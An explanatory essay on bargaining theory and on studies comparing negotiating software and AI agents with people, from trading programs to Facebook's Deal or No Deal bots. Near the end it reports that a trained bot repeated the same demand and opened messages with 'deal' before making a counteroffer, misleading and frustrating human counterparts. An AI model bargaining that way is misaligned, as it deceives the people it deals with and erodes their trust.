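# Whether AI outperforms people in constrained negotiations, and what follows for automated bargaining

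## What bargaining is, and what makes a negotiation constrained

Bargaining is the process by which parties who would all gain from a deal try to settle its terms, as in house sales, wage claims and coalition talks. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, the economist Abhinay Muthoo (2000) describes the players in a bargaining situation as sharing an interest in co-operating but disagreeing about how. The idea goes back at least to a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, which describes two individuals who have a chance to collaborate for mutual benefit. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein quote this description at the start of their survey, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*.

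Software now does some bargaining for people and firms. Whether it bargains better than they would depends on the kind of negotiation and on what "better" means. The terms for describing both come mostly from economics and business schools, and one small sale can introduce most of them.

### One sale, one price

Suppose a seller will take no less than $40 for a used bicycle, and a buyer will pay no more than $100. These are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept before walking away. Reservation values usually come from outside the negotiation. The seller may have a standing offer of $40 from a dealer, and the buyer may have seen a similar bicycle in a shop for $100. A party's BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", is what it gets if the talks fail. According to the Harvard Law School Program on Negotiation's *reservation point* page, a negotiator at the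 reservation point is indifferent between taking the deal and pursuing the BATNA.

People often use the two terms interchangeably, which does little harm when price is the only issue but matters more when there are several. A job candidate's BATNA may be a single rival offer, but many packages of salary, location and holiday could be exactly as good as that offer, and all of them are at the candidate's limit.

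The prices between $40 and $100 form the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). James Sebenius points out in *BATNAs in negotiation* that the attractiveness of each side's BATNA determines whether this zone exists and where it lies. If the dealer raises the standing offer to $60, the zone shrinks to between $60 and $100 before the negotiation starts. If the dealer offers $110, there is no zone, and the correct result is no sale.

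The $60 between the two reservation values is the surplus, or pie, which is the total the two sides gain from a deal compared with their alternatives. At a price of $65, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $35. Their pie shares, the fractions of the surplus each side gets, are about 42% and 58%. An even split would require a price of $70.

Neither the buyer nor the seller can compute their pie share, because each knows only their own reservation value. The buyer knows that she paid $35 less than her limit, but not whether the seller could have gone another $25 lower or only $5. This is a large part of why researchers study bargaining through exercises in which they set both values themselves.

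Muthoo separates two properties of any bargaining outcome, its efficiency and its distribution. Efficiency here means the surplus achieved as a fraction of the largest surplus possible. In the bicycle sale, that fraction is either one or zero, because any price in the zone realizes the whole $60 and a breakdown realizes nothing. Muthoo also counts costly delay as a loss of efficiency, as when a strike comes before a wage deal that the two sides could have reached at the start. Distribution is how the two sides divide the surplus. A buyer who haggles the price down from $65 to $60 gains $5 at the seller's expense. Negotiation researchers call this value claiming, and no bargainer can claim more than the $60 available.

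### Two issues and a bigger pie

Ruth and Omar now negotiate over two issues, A and B. Issue A is worth 80 points to Ruth and 20 to Omar, and issue B is worth 20 to Ruth and 80 to Omar. Half of an issue is worth half its points. If they fail to agree, both get zero.

The obvious fair deal is to halve both issues. Ruth gets 40 points from A and 10 from B, for a total of 50, and Omar also gets 50. But if Ruth takes all of A and Omar takes all of B, each gets 80. The total rises from 100 to 160, so the halving deal is only 62.5% efficient. Increasing the surplus in this way is called value creation.

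Both deals split the pie 50-50, so we can't identify the better deal from the pie share alone. A larger share can even be worth less, because 60% of a 100-point pie is 60 points, while half of a 160-point pie is 80.

Once they have made the trade, one side can gain more only if the other loses much more. Ruth can get above 80 only by taking part of issue B, and Omar loses four points for each point she gains. If she takes everything, she has 100 and he has zero, which is the same total they got by halving the issues. If the deal also includes a cash payment, Ruth can ask for cash and leave issue B with Omar, which changes how much each of them gets without reducing the total. In many negotiation exercises, salary serves as this payment.

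Trading across issues is usually called logrolling. According to the Program on Negotiation's *logrolling* page, it requires a negotiator to know the other side's priorities as well as her own. This requirement brings creating value into conflict with claiming it. To find the trade, Ruth has to let Omar know that she cares about A, but once he knows how much she cares, he can demand more in return for it.

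Negotiators have a well-known habit of assuming, without checking, that their counterpart values every issue the same way and to the same extent as they do. The psychologists Max Bazerman and Margaret Neale named this the "fixed-pie bias", according to *Learn How to Negotiate Using Logrolling* (2022), in the magazine CSQ. More issues seem to make negotiating harder. In two studies reported in *When less is more*, Arnold and O'Connor found that negotiators with more issues to resolve set lower goals and understood their partners' interests less accurately.

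People sometimes bargain well, though. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants had to discover both the prices and the set of issues worth including in a deal. They often traded the efficient set even though they lacked information about individual parts of it. Good agreements depended critically on a rule that let participants make deals on bundles of issues. An experiment that compared people with a program but forced the people to settle one issue at a time would therefore put them at a disadvantage.

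### From constrained to open-ended

A constrained negotiation is one whose parties, issues, payoffs, permitted moves and end point are all fixed in advance. In an open-ended negotiation, the parties must also work out which issues to negotiate, what they want, who takes part or when it ends. Most real negotiations lie somewhere between the two. These five features help to place a case, as does a sixth, whether the parties will meet again. This matters because a bluff that works once may hurt the bluffer in later dealings with a counterpart who remembers it.

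| | Price haggle | Scored job-offer exercise | Supplier contract | Peace treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | Price | A closed list, such as salary, bonus, start date and location | A core list, to which either side can add clauses | In dispute from the start |
| Payoffs | Each side has a rough limit in mind | A score sheet gives every outcome a value | Estimates that depend on future demand, costs and risk | Contested even within each side |
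| Number of parties | Two | Two | Two, with rival suppliers in reach | Several, and attendance is itself a subject of negotiation |
| Permitted moves | Talk, offers, walking away | Messages and formal offers | Drafts, audits, calls to someone's boss | Almost anything, including more fighting |
| Time limit | None, but people lose patience | A set number of rounds | An expiry date that both sides can extend | Deadlines that slip |
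| Meeting again | Rarely | No | Usually | Unavoidable |

The job-offer exercise has more issues than the haggle but is more constrained, because the number of issues matters less than whether the parties can add to them. Real sales of a single item often come to include other terms. Mary Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation*, a handout for MIT students, gives the example of a house sale that also covers curtains the seller does not care about, a later moving date so that the seller's family can finish the school year, and permission for the buyer to store books in the garage months early. Each added term is a small concession for one side and worth a good deal to the other.

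Computer scientists drew much the same distinction when they began to build bargaining programs. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, describe negotiation as a search through a space of possible agreements, with one dimension for each issue. In the simplest case, one party can only accept or reject a finished offer. In a less restricted negotiation, the parties can make counter-proposals that change the values of the issues. In the least restricted, they can also add or remove issues, as when a car salesman throws in a year's free insurance, which changes the dimensions of the space during the search.

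Software has generally not been used for that last category. *An Automated Negotiation Literature review* (2020) divides a negotiation setting into the agents, a protocol for their communication and a scenario, which consists of a domain and a preference profile for each agent. A programmer has to specify all of these before the negotiation can run, so it is constrained from the start.

Payoffs can be fixed without being public. In a scored exercise, each side normally sees only its own score sheet, and only the researchers see both. But fixed payoffs prevent negotiators from changing each other's preferences, as they can in life. Jennings and colleagues give the example of a salesman who persuades a buyer that security matters more than speed in a car, and so changes what the buyer is looking for. In a scored exercise, an argument can change what a player believes about the other side, but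 not how much the player's own outcomes are worth.

A scored exercise with only two parties gives no credit for finding another buyer, which can be a seller's best move. In *3-D Negotiation Strategy*, Sebenius describes a small packaging company whose owners were deep in price talks to sell to one of three larger packaging firms. Their instinct was to argue for a higher valuation and start a bidding war. Sebenius and his colleague David Lax suggested approaching a big consumer goods company that was already a customer and might pay for exclusive access to the technology. The owners opened talks with it and found a much higher potential price, which also put pressure on the packaging firms to raise their offers. This is an adviser's account of his own success, with no figures, so it is weak evidence about how often such a move works.

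Rules about permitted moves can leave almost no room for bargaining. Jennings and colleagues mention auctions designed so that a bidder can do no better than bid up to its true reservation value. Strategic skill gives no advantage in such auctions, so they can't be used to compare the strategic skill of people and machines.

### What "outperform" can mean

A claim that AI outperforms people at negotiation could mean at least five things, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

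The most natural reading of "AI outperforms people" is that the system takes a larger share of the pie than a human opponent does. This is a claim about value claiming, and it depends on who the human is and how the researcher treats failed talks. For example, a program that buys bicycles and refuses to pay more than $45 would gain $55 of the $60 pie, or 92%, when it succeeds. If half the sellers walk away, its average gain is $27.50, which is less than the $35 that the buyer in the first example got by settling at $65. A study that counted only completed deals would still rank the program first.

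Another reading is that two copies of the system reach more joint surplus than two people do. If pairs of people tend to halve both issues in the Ruth and Omar problem, and pairs of programs tend to trade them, then the programs have outperformed the people by 60 points. That is an achievement, but it is very little evidence of how a program would do against a person. For example, a program that discloses all its priorities in the opening message would do very well against a copy of itself but could do very badly against a different opponent.

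Researchers can also measure how close a result comes to a computed optimum, instead of comparing it with what people achieve. The optimum is a single number, 160 in the two-issue example, and measuring against it shows when a machine has only beaten people who did poorly. But computing it requires full knowledge of both sides' payoffs. That is easy with a score sheet, hard for a supplier contract, and impossible for a peace treaty, which has no such number.

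A bargainer should also avoid bad deals. The Program on Negotiation's *reservation price* page lists two mistakes: accepting a deal that is worse than the BATNA, and rejecting one that is better. A bargainer can make either mistake and still have an impressive average. Some exercises test for the first mistake directly by having no zone of possible agreement. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adapts negotiation exercises from business school courses, includes a land sale in which the price limits overlap, but the buyer insists on full freedom to use the site and the seller insists on keeping its current use. No sum of money can resolve that conflict, so the right move is to leave without a deal.

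Finally, the system may save time or money. An agent that gains $30 on the bicycle where its owner would have gained $35 is the worse negotiator, but the owner may still prefer it if haggling would have taken up an evening. For a firm with thousands of small contracts that no employee would have time to renegotiate, the alternative is no negotiation at all, and a mediocre agent could easily do better than that. This standard is the least related to skill and probably the easiest of the five to meet.

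### What a language model agent is, and how it makes an offer

In computer science, an agent is roughly a program that acts on its own within some environment to meet the objectives its designers gave it. According to Jennings and colleagues, a negotiating agent need only be able to make proposals and respond to them. A short program that lowers a price every hour until someone buys would nearly qualify.

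Language model agents are more recent. A large language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that produces text in reply to the text it receives. It becomes a negotiating agent when someone gives it a goal, private information and the power to make and accept offers. The person or firm it bargains for is its principal.

In practice, ordinary software runs the conversation. Before the talks begin, it gives the model written instructions describing the model's role, the issues, the value of each outcome and the BATNA. Whenever the counterpart sends a message, the software passes it to the model along with the conversation so far, and the model generates a reply.

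A reply such as "I could probably do $70" is only text. A computer cannot score or execute it, and people might disagree about whether it is an offer. So the system needs a second channel with a fixed field for each term, such as the price or start date, where the other side can accept or reject the terms. Zhu and colleagues let negotiators exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. In sessions with people, a deal closed when one side explicitly accepted the structured terms through the web interface. In sessions between models, each model wrote out the final terms separately, and the software checked that both versions were correctly formatted and matched. This step can fail even after a sensible conversation. Some models added explanations to otherwise correct terms, which made the output invalid.

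In an exercise, an accepted offer is binding only in that the researchers score it. In commerce, the principal must give the agent authority to commit and connect it to a system that carries out the accepted terms, such as one for ordering or payment. Whether a court would then hold the principal to the bargain is a separate legal question.

Developers often add scaffolding, meaning extra software steps that make the model track the state of the talks and plan before it replies. In the version that Zhu and colleagues built, one step has the model infer what the other side wants, and another sets goals and tactics for the coming round, before the model writes its message. Such experiments test the model together with its instructions and scaffolding, so two studies that name the same model may have tested rather different negotiators.

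## What theory says a perfect bargainer could gain

Economists have worked out what would happen in several kinds of negotiation if both sides reasoned without error and wanted only the best terms for themselves. The results show the limits of what any bargainer, human or machine, could gain by being cleverer. They also describe some behavior that real people refuse to accept.

### Splitting a known pie

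In the simplest case, each side knows what the other stands to gain. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, left out the haggling and looked for the agreement that reasonable parties should reach. His solution is the deal that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what the deal is worth to each side, and d₁ and d₂ are what each gets if the talks fail. Only this rule meets four conditions. No other deal is better for both sides, and parties in identical positions get identical shares. The units in which each side measures value make no difference, and neither does removing options that the parties would not have chosen.

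In the bicycle sale, the product is (p − 40) × (100 − p), which is largest at a price of $70, the even split. If the dealer raises the standing offer to $60, the solution moves to $80, so the seller gains $10 from a better BATNA without any bargaining skill. In Ruth and Omar's two-issue problem, splitting both issues evenly gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500, and trading them gives 80 × 80 = 6,400, so Nash's solution is the trade.

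Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modeled the haggling itself. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, with no limit on the number of rounds, and delay makes a payoff worth less to both. Each has a discount factor, δ, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps if it comes one round later. Rubinstein required each player's plan to be the best choice at every point in the game, which rules out empty threats such as "give me 99% or I will refuse everything."

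Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when it is her turn to propose, and y the share that player 2 keeps when it is his. She has to offer him just enough that he would not rather wait for his own turn, which is δ₂y, so x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Putting the two together gives the first mover's share:

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first mover gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If player 2 is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, the first mover's share rises to 71%. If the first mover has the 0.8 factor instead, her share falls to 36%. When both are equally patient and the rounds are very short, the split approaches 50-50, which is also Nash's solution. In every case the players agree immediately, because both can predict how further bargaining would end.

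Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each round. In that case, the first mover gets the whole pie if her cost is even slightly lower than the other player's. Taken literally, this strongly favors software, since another round of haggling takes a program almost no effort but takes up a person's time. But the result assumes that the person will concede as soon as it is rational to do so.

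### The 84–16 split that people refuse

Ochs and Roth (1989) tested this kind of reasoning in short games with a fixed last round. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) reused one of these games in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI* to match people with a language model. In this game, two players have up to three stages to agree on how to divide 100 points. Player 1 proposes in the first and third stages, and player 2 in the second. Each stage of delay reduces player 1's points to 60% of their previous value and player 2's to 40%. If they never agree, both get zero.

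We can solve the game by starting at the end:

1. In the third stage, player 2 gets nothing by refusing, so he should accept almost any offer. Player 1 keeps about 100 points.
2. In the second stage, player 1 knows that she can get 100 points by waiting, and those are worth 60 to her now. Player 2 has to offer her 60, and he keeps 40.
3. In the first stage, those 40 points are worth 16 to player 2, because he would have to wait for them. Player 1 offers him 16 and keeps 84.

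Self-interested players should therefore agree at once on 84 to 16. With the same discount factors but no last stage, Rubinstein's formula gives player 1 about 79, so the right to make the final offer is worth about five points to her.

People do not bargain as the theory predicts. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Supplementary information for Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, report a replication with students in Oslo and Copenhagen, who played 250 games of each version. In the two-stage versions, player 2 makes the last offer, so the most he can get by waiting is 100 points times his discount factor. The table shows the first offer to player 2.

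| Version | Offer if both care only about money | Average in the tenth game, 1989 | Average over all games, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages, discount factors 0.6 and 0.4 | 16 | 43.9 | 43.4 |
| Two stages, discount factors 0.6 and 0.4 | 40 | 47.8 | 42.3 |
| Two stages, discount factors 0.6 and 0.6 | 60 | 49.9 | 45.4 |

The predicted offer almost quadruples from the top row to the bottom, but the actual offers hardly change. People seem to start from an even split and adjust it slightly in their own favor, whatever the rules imply.

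People also reject offers that are worth more to them than their own counteroffers. In the three-stage replication, player 2 rejected 32 of the 250 first offers, and in 31 of those cases he proposed terms worth less to him than the offer he had refused. On average, these counteroffers would have given him about 63 points, equivalent to only 25 after the reduction for delay.

One explanation is that people care about fairness and will give up money to punish a greedy offer. Ochs and Roth suggested that their players were weighing something other than money. Another explanation is that people do not work backwards from the final round. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) recorded which information players looked up on a computer display, and found that they looked ahead only a little. Players also offered robots only slightly less than they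 offered people, which is hard to explain by fairness. With training, people quickly learned to work backwards, and when they bargained with untrained players, offers ended up halfway between the usual average and the equilibrium.

Both explanations are probably right. Limited foresight can't explain the refusals in the last stage of the replication, because there was nothing left to foresee. Thirteen games got that far, with an average offer of 36 points, and player 2 refused in 11 of them. But those pairs had already failed to agree twice, and after the delay 36 points were worth only about six of the original ones, so player 2 lost little by refusing out of spite.

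An 84 to 16 split may therefore be a bad opening offer for a program facing a person. The students who proposed first in the replication asked for about 57 points, and their opponents accepted about 87% of the time, which averages roughly 49 points, not counting gains in later stages. By the same rough count, a program that asked for 84 would do better only if more than about 60% of people accepted. The equilibrium doesn't predict whether they would, so a program would have to learn that from data on people.

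### When neither side knows the other's limit

Real bargainers rarely know each other's reservation values. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and a seller who each know their own value for an object but only the range and probabilities of the other's. If the two ranges overlap, every value within them is possible, both parties take part voluntarily, and no outsider puts in money, then no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. The result applies to haggling, sealed bids, mediators and software. Better reasoning cannot remove this limit, because the proof already assumes that both sides play as well as they can.

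Getting both parties to state their limits honestly would cost more than they gain from the trade. Suppose a mediator asks each party for their limit and orders a sale whenever the buyer's is higher. If the buyer's answer affects her price, she will understate her limit. According to a textbook chapter, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, the mediator can get an honest answer from her only by giving her the entire gain from the trade, and the same is true of the seller. In the bicycle sale, the buyer would pay only the seller's $40, the seller would receive the buyer's full $100, and someone else would have to supply the missing $60. Without that money, buyers understate their limits, sellers overstate theirs, and some sales that would benefit both don't happen.

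In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Half of all pairs could gain from trading, and in those pairs the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by about $33 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that among pairs who reach a deal, value must exceed cost by at least $50 on average, "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be." Some pairs with little to gain must therefore fail to trade. Under the best possible mechanism, pairs trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25.

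A simple game can reach this optimum. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of her cost plus $25, and the buyer bids two-thirds of his value plus $8.33. A seller with a cost of $40 asks for $51.67. A buyer who values the bicycle at $100 bids $75, and they trade at $63.33. But a buyer who values it at $60 bids only $48.33, so they don't trade, even though there was $20 to share and neither made a mistake.

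The best mechanism in this example loses about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but they are the ones with the least to gain. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, put its expected gains at 9/64, on a scale where the largest value is 1, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile trade went through. The mechanism therefore captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. Kang and Vondrák also calculate that a fixed price of $50, which both sides can accept or reject without bargaining, captures 75%, about nine percentage points less than the best mechanism.

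Other distributions of values can be worse. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that when the two values are independent, the best mechanism always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had placed this guarantee between 32% and 74%. The loss per person is largest with one buyer and one seller, and shrinks towards zero as the numbers on both sides grow. A seller's agent that finds more buyers may therefore do more good than one that haggles better.

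### How much people leave behind

Real bargaining falls well below the ceiling the theorem sets. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations at wholesale used-car auctions in the United States, where dealers buy from other dealers and from large owners such as banks and rental companies. Each car is first auctioned with a secret minimum price set by the seller. If the bidding falls short of that price, the seller and the highest bidder bargain by alternating offers. Larsen used the auction prices to estimate what buyers would pay. The auction price also serves as the first offer in the bargaining, so Larsen used sellers' responses to it to put bounds on what they would accept.

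About 35% of these negotiations failed, and in more than half of the failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The lost gains were 17–23% of those available for dealers' cars and 12–20% for the large owners' cars. Private information alone accounts for very little of this loss. Larsen estimates that the best possible mechanism would fall only about $9 to $59 short of perfect trade, while actual bargaining over dealers' cars fell $377 to $1,123 short of that mechanism.

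These negotiators bargain for a living, so amateurs might do worse. Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets*, applied similar methods to eBay and found that, for the median product, 43% of negotiations end in an impasse even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. This is a share of negotiations, not of money, so it can't be compared directly with the 12–23% loss on cars.

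People also bargain in fairly predictable ways. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found that people in seven settings, from rickshaw rides to trade tariffs, favor offers halfway between the last two. An opponent who always did this would be easy to exploit with an extreme opening offer. But Keniston and colleagues show that the habit can also arise between fully rational players, so it isn't necessarily a weakness. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) found the same habit in eBay negotiations, and also found that players in the stronger position got better results.

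### What is left for a machine to win

When price is the only issue and the parties would reach a deal anyway, a better agent can only gain at the other side's expense. If the other side then uses an equally good agent, the advantage disappears, but both sides have still paid for the software.

An avoided impasse is different, because both sides gain from it. The used-car figures suggest that up to about a fifth of the possible gains in that market could be recovered. Whether software could recover them depends largely on why talks fail. It might do better than people who lose their tempers or misjudge how far the other side can go. But if talks fail because each side is deliberately holding out for more, a better agent might hold out harder. Larsen's data do not establish why talks fail. He lists several possible causes, including the bargaining procedure itself and the chance that his benchmark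 is too complicated for any real market to use.

A perfect agent could reduce the total gains from trade while getting the best result for its principal. Suppose that it buys for someone who values an object at $100, that the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and that it can make one final offer. An offer of $80 would succeed 80% of the time and gain $20, for an average of $16. An offer of $50 would succeed only half the time but gain $50, for an average of $25, and no other offer does better. So the agent offers $50, half the worthwhile sales fall through, and a quarter of the possible surplus is lost.

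With several issues, both sides can also gain from trades like Ruth and Omar's. Theory gives less guidance on how much of this gain they can achieve when their priorities are private. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, notes that economists have done little work on negotiations with several issues, payments and private information about each issue. Bochet and colleagues found in the laboratory that people sometimes make the efficient trade anyway, so experiments are needed to show whether a machine would do better.

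Constrained negotiations suit software because the best play can be calculated once the moves, the payoffs and the last round are fixed. Reaching the 84–16 result takes three short steps that most people do not take unprompted, and a program can do the same for 300 stages. A job-offer exercise with five issues and five options for each has 3,125 possible packages, and a program can rank them all in less time than a person needs to read the score sheet. Developers can also have a program play against itself millions of times, because the payoffs provide a score for every game. Researchers can then compare its play with the computed answer, as they have done with language model agents in supply-chain negotiations.

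However, the $25 rule is optimal only if both sides have correct beliefs about the range of each other's values and about each other's beliefs. The calculation also requires a list of packages to rank and a last round to work back from, which a negotiation lacks while its issues are still in dispute.

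## Purpose-built bargaining programs tested against people

Researchers have tested bargaining programs against people since the late 1980s. Before general language models, developers built each program for one game or a narrow family of games and gave it a specific method for choosing offers. The method mattered a great deal because the offer that theory recommends can be a poor one when the other player is a person, as in the 84–16 game.

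### Programs and people in one market

*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reports the first experiment in which people and IBM's trading programs traded in the same laboratory market. In a continuous double auction, the mechanism that financial exchanges use most, buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any moment. A trade happens as soon as a bid reaches an asking price. In the laboratory, traders receive private limit prices, which serve as their reservation values. As in the bicycle sale, price is the only issue, but the traders cannot talk and each has several possible counterparts.

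The IBM team tested two kinds of program. One, ZIP ("zero-intelligence plus"), which the computer scientist Dave Cliff invented in 1996, keeps a profit margin and adjusts it in response to market activity. A ZIP seller with a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10% asks for $2.20. It raises the margin if a trade occurs at a higher price than its own and cuts the margin if a trade occurs at a lower one.

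The other program, GD, takes its name from the economists Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut. It uses recent offers to estimate how likely each possible price is to lead to a trade. For a buyer considering a bid of p, the estimate is

(A + S) / (A + S + R)

where A is the number of accepted bids at or below p, S is the number of asking prices at or below p, and R is the number of rejected bids at or above p. The program multiplies this chance by the profit it would make at that price, and bids where the product is highest. Suppose its limit is $100. If a $60 bid has a 50% chance and a $70 bid an 80% chance, the bids are worth $20 and $24 on average, so it bids $70.

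IBM ran six experiments, each with equal numbers of people and programs. The team scored each trader's profit as a percentage of what the trader would have earned if every trade had taken place at the price that balances supply and demand. A trader who scored above 100% took some of the profit that others would have made at that price. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review that Cliff co-wrote, reports that the programs averaged 102.6% and the people 87.6%, and that the programs did better in all six experiments. The programs also earned 41% more raw profit. That gap is much wider than the gap in scores, which suggests that their limit prices also gave them more to earn.

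The result surprised the IBM team, because markets of only people or only programs had come close to perfect efficiency in earlier experiments. It received press coverage around the world, but nobody published a replication for a decade.

*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) reports four sessions, each with six people and six programs trading for ten rounds of three minutes. Each person had the same limit prices as one of the programs, so the doubt about IBM's raw profits does not apply here. The people received £20 for taking part, and the two best traders received bonuses of £40 and £20. Two sessions used ZIP, and two used GDX, a later version of GD that also considers what the program might earn on a unit by waiting to trade it.

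| Program | Programs' extra profit over people | Programs' score | People's score | Efficiency of the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP, first session | 5% | 101.0% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| ZIP, second session | 11% | 103.7% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| GDX, first session | 36% | 105.5% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| GDX, second session | 35% | 107.4% | 80.9% | 94.3% |

GDX claimed more value than ZIP, but markets with GDX lost 6–8% of the available surplus, while markets with ZIP lost less than 2%. The people trading against GDX earned less both because it took a larger share and because some worthwhile trades never happened.

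Speed was probably part of the programs' advantage. Both teams slowed the programs down to give people a chance to trade, usually to one action per second unless something happened in the market, but a person still needs longer than that to read a screen and type a price. IBM's slowest programs waited five seconds between actions and acted sooner only when a trade took place. They also won, but only in a single experiment. De Luca and Cliff also tested GDX against ZIP. When the programs took turns without a time limit, GDX won about 99% of the contests. In real time it won only 67%, because ZIP calculates prices faster.

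The people in the 2011 sessions had no professional experience of electronic trading. De Luca and Cliff said they would like to see further tests against professional traders, and tests with programs slowed to human reaction times. In a second paper that year, *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, they instead tested another program, Adaptive-Aggressive, which did even better against people than GDX.

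### Agents that bargained over several issues

If one trader refuses a trading program's price, another may take it, but an agent bargaining with one person has no such alternative. In *Automated Negotiations* (2010), Lin and Kraus reviewed the main attempts to build such agents that researchers had tested with people. Most of these agents exchanged structured offers and did not have to understand ordinary sentences.

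| Agent | Game | How it chose offers | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomat | The board game Diplomacy | Five modules with adjustable "personality traits", some randomness, and estimates of whether rivals would keep promises | Played well, but in too few games for a firm result |
| AutONA | Price and quantity of a product | Estimates of what each seller would accept, based on earlier talks | Worse than people at first, about equal after adjustment |
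| Cliff-Edge | One-shot offers, such as dividing a sum of money | Offered more after a refusal and less after an acceptance | Earned more than the average person |
| Colored Trails (Ficici and Pfeffer) | Trading colored chips to cross a board | Models of human reasoning, fitted to games between people | About equal to people |
| Colored Trails (Gal and colleagues) | The same game, with a single proposal | Predicted which trades a person would accept, then chose the best of them | Better than people |
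| Guessing Heuristic | A sale with several issues | Inferred the other side's priorities from its offers, and conceded step by step | Lost ground to human buyers |
| QOAgent | Several issues, with a deadline and a cost of delay | Guessed which of a few types it faced, then looked for offers whose worst result was acceptable | Scored higher than people and reached more deals |

Lin and Kraus mostly report who did better, without sample sizes or margins, so the table can't show whether an advantage was large enough to matter. None of the agents in the table used equilibrium strategies. In experiments with agents that did, the agents kept repeating the same offer, people became frustrated, and the talks often ended without a deal.

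The Guessing Heuristic agent did well with a copy of itself but less well with people. Its developers first compared pairs of agents with pairs of people, and the agents usually did better in the buyer's role. When people then bought from the agent, they did somewhat better than agents had done in the same role. The developers attributed this to people forcing the agent to concede more than they conceded themselves.

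QOAgent has the best claim to have beaten people at a bargaining task with several issues. It assumes that the counterpart is one of a few types, such as someone focused on the long term, and uses each message to revise the probability of each type. Researchers later compared language models with similar Bayesian agents. Lin and Kraus report that QOAgent raised the two sides' combined score as well as its own, so it did not win simply by demanding more. But Kraus helped develop QOAgent. Its designers also chose the list of possible types, and it might have done worse against a counterpart who fit none of them.

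Most of this work focused on agents that bargain with other agents. The main contest in the field is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), held every year since 2010. Even when its entrants bargain with people, the contest ranks the programs against one another, so the winner may still do worse than a person would in the same role. *Automating Negotiation* (Communications of the ACM, 2018) describes how Tim Baarslag, one of ANAC's organizers, wrote an algorithm to help buy a house and paid only $1,500 more than the next-highest bidder offered. The magazine used the story to introduce the idea that computers are starting to outperform people at negotiation. Buyers hope to win by a narrow margin, but a single purchase isn't enough to tell whether the algorithm was good or Baarslag was lucky.

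### Deal or No Deal

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained a program at Facebook to bargain in plain English. The task is Ruth and Omar's problem with more items. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private point values for them, and the whole set is worth 10 points to each player. The players exchange messages, then separately enter the division they think they agreed on. Both get zero if their entries conflict or if they give up, which they can do after ten turns.

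Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, because it was trained to sound like a person rather than to score points. The team then tried two ways to fix this.

One remedy was self-play, in which one copy of the network practiced against another and the training made messages that led to high scores more likely. Only one copy learned, because when both did, their messages drifted away from human language. The other remedy was to look ahead during the conversation. At each turn the program drafted ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the highest average score.

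In the table below, the program's average score comes first and its opponent's second. Failed talks count as zero, except in the last column.

| Version | Against the imitation network | Against people | Talks with people that ended in a deal | Against people, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| Self-play | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
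| Looking ahead | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

The version that combined both remedies outscored its human opponents, by a wide margin if we count only completed deals. But it did so mainly by making the talks worse for both sides. It would have been a poor choice for a principal, because it averaged 4.6 points against people, while people who bargained with each other averaged 6.0.

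Self-play also did not help against people. Adding it to the version that looked ahead raised the score against the imitation network from 7.3 to 8.3, but lowered the score against people from 5.2 to 4.6. The program had learned from the imitation network that stubbornness works, because that network accepted a deal in 94% of its talks with the strongest version. People were much more willing to walk away. Lewis and colleagues found that their program tended to rephrase the same demand each turn, and that people often preferred zero points to giving in. It also began some messages with words like "deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated people.

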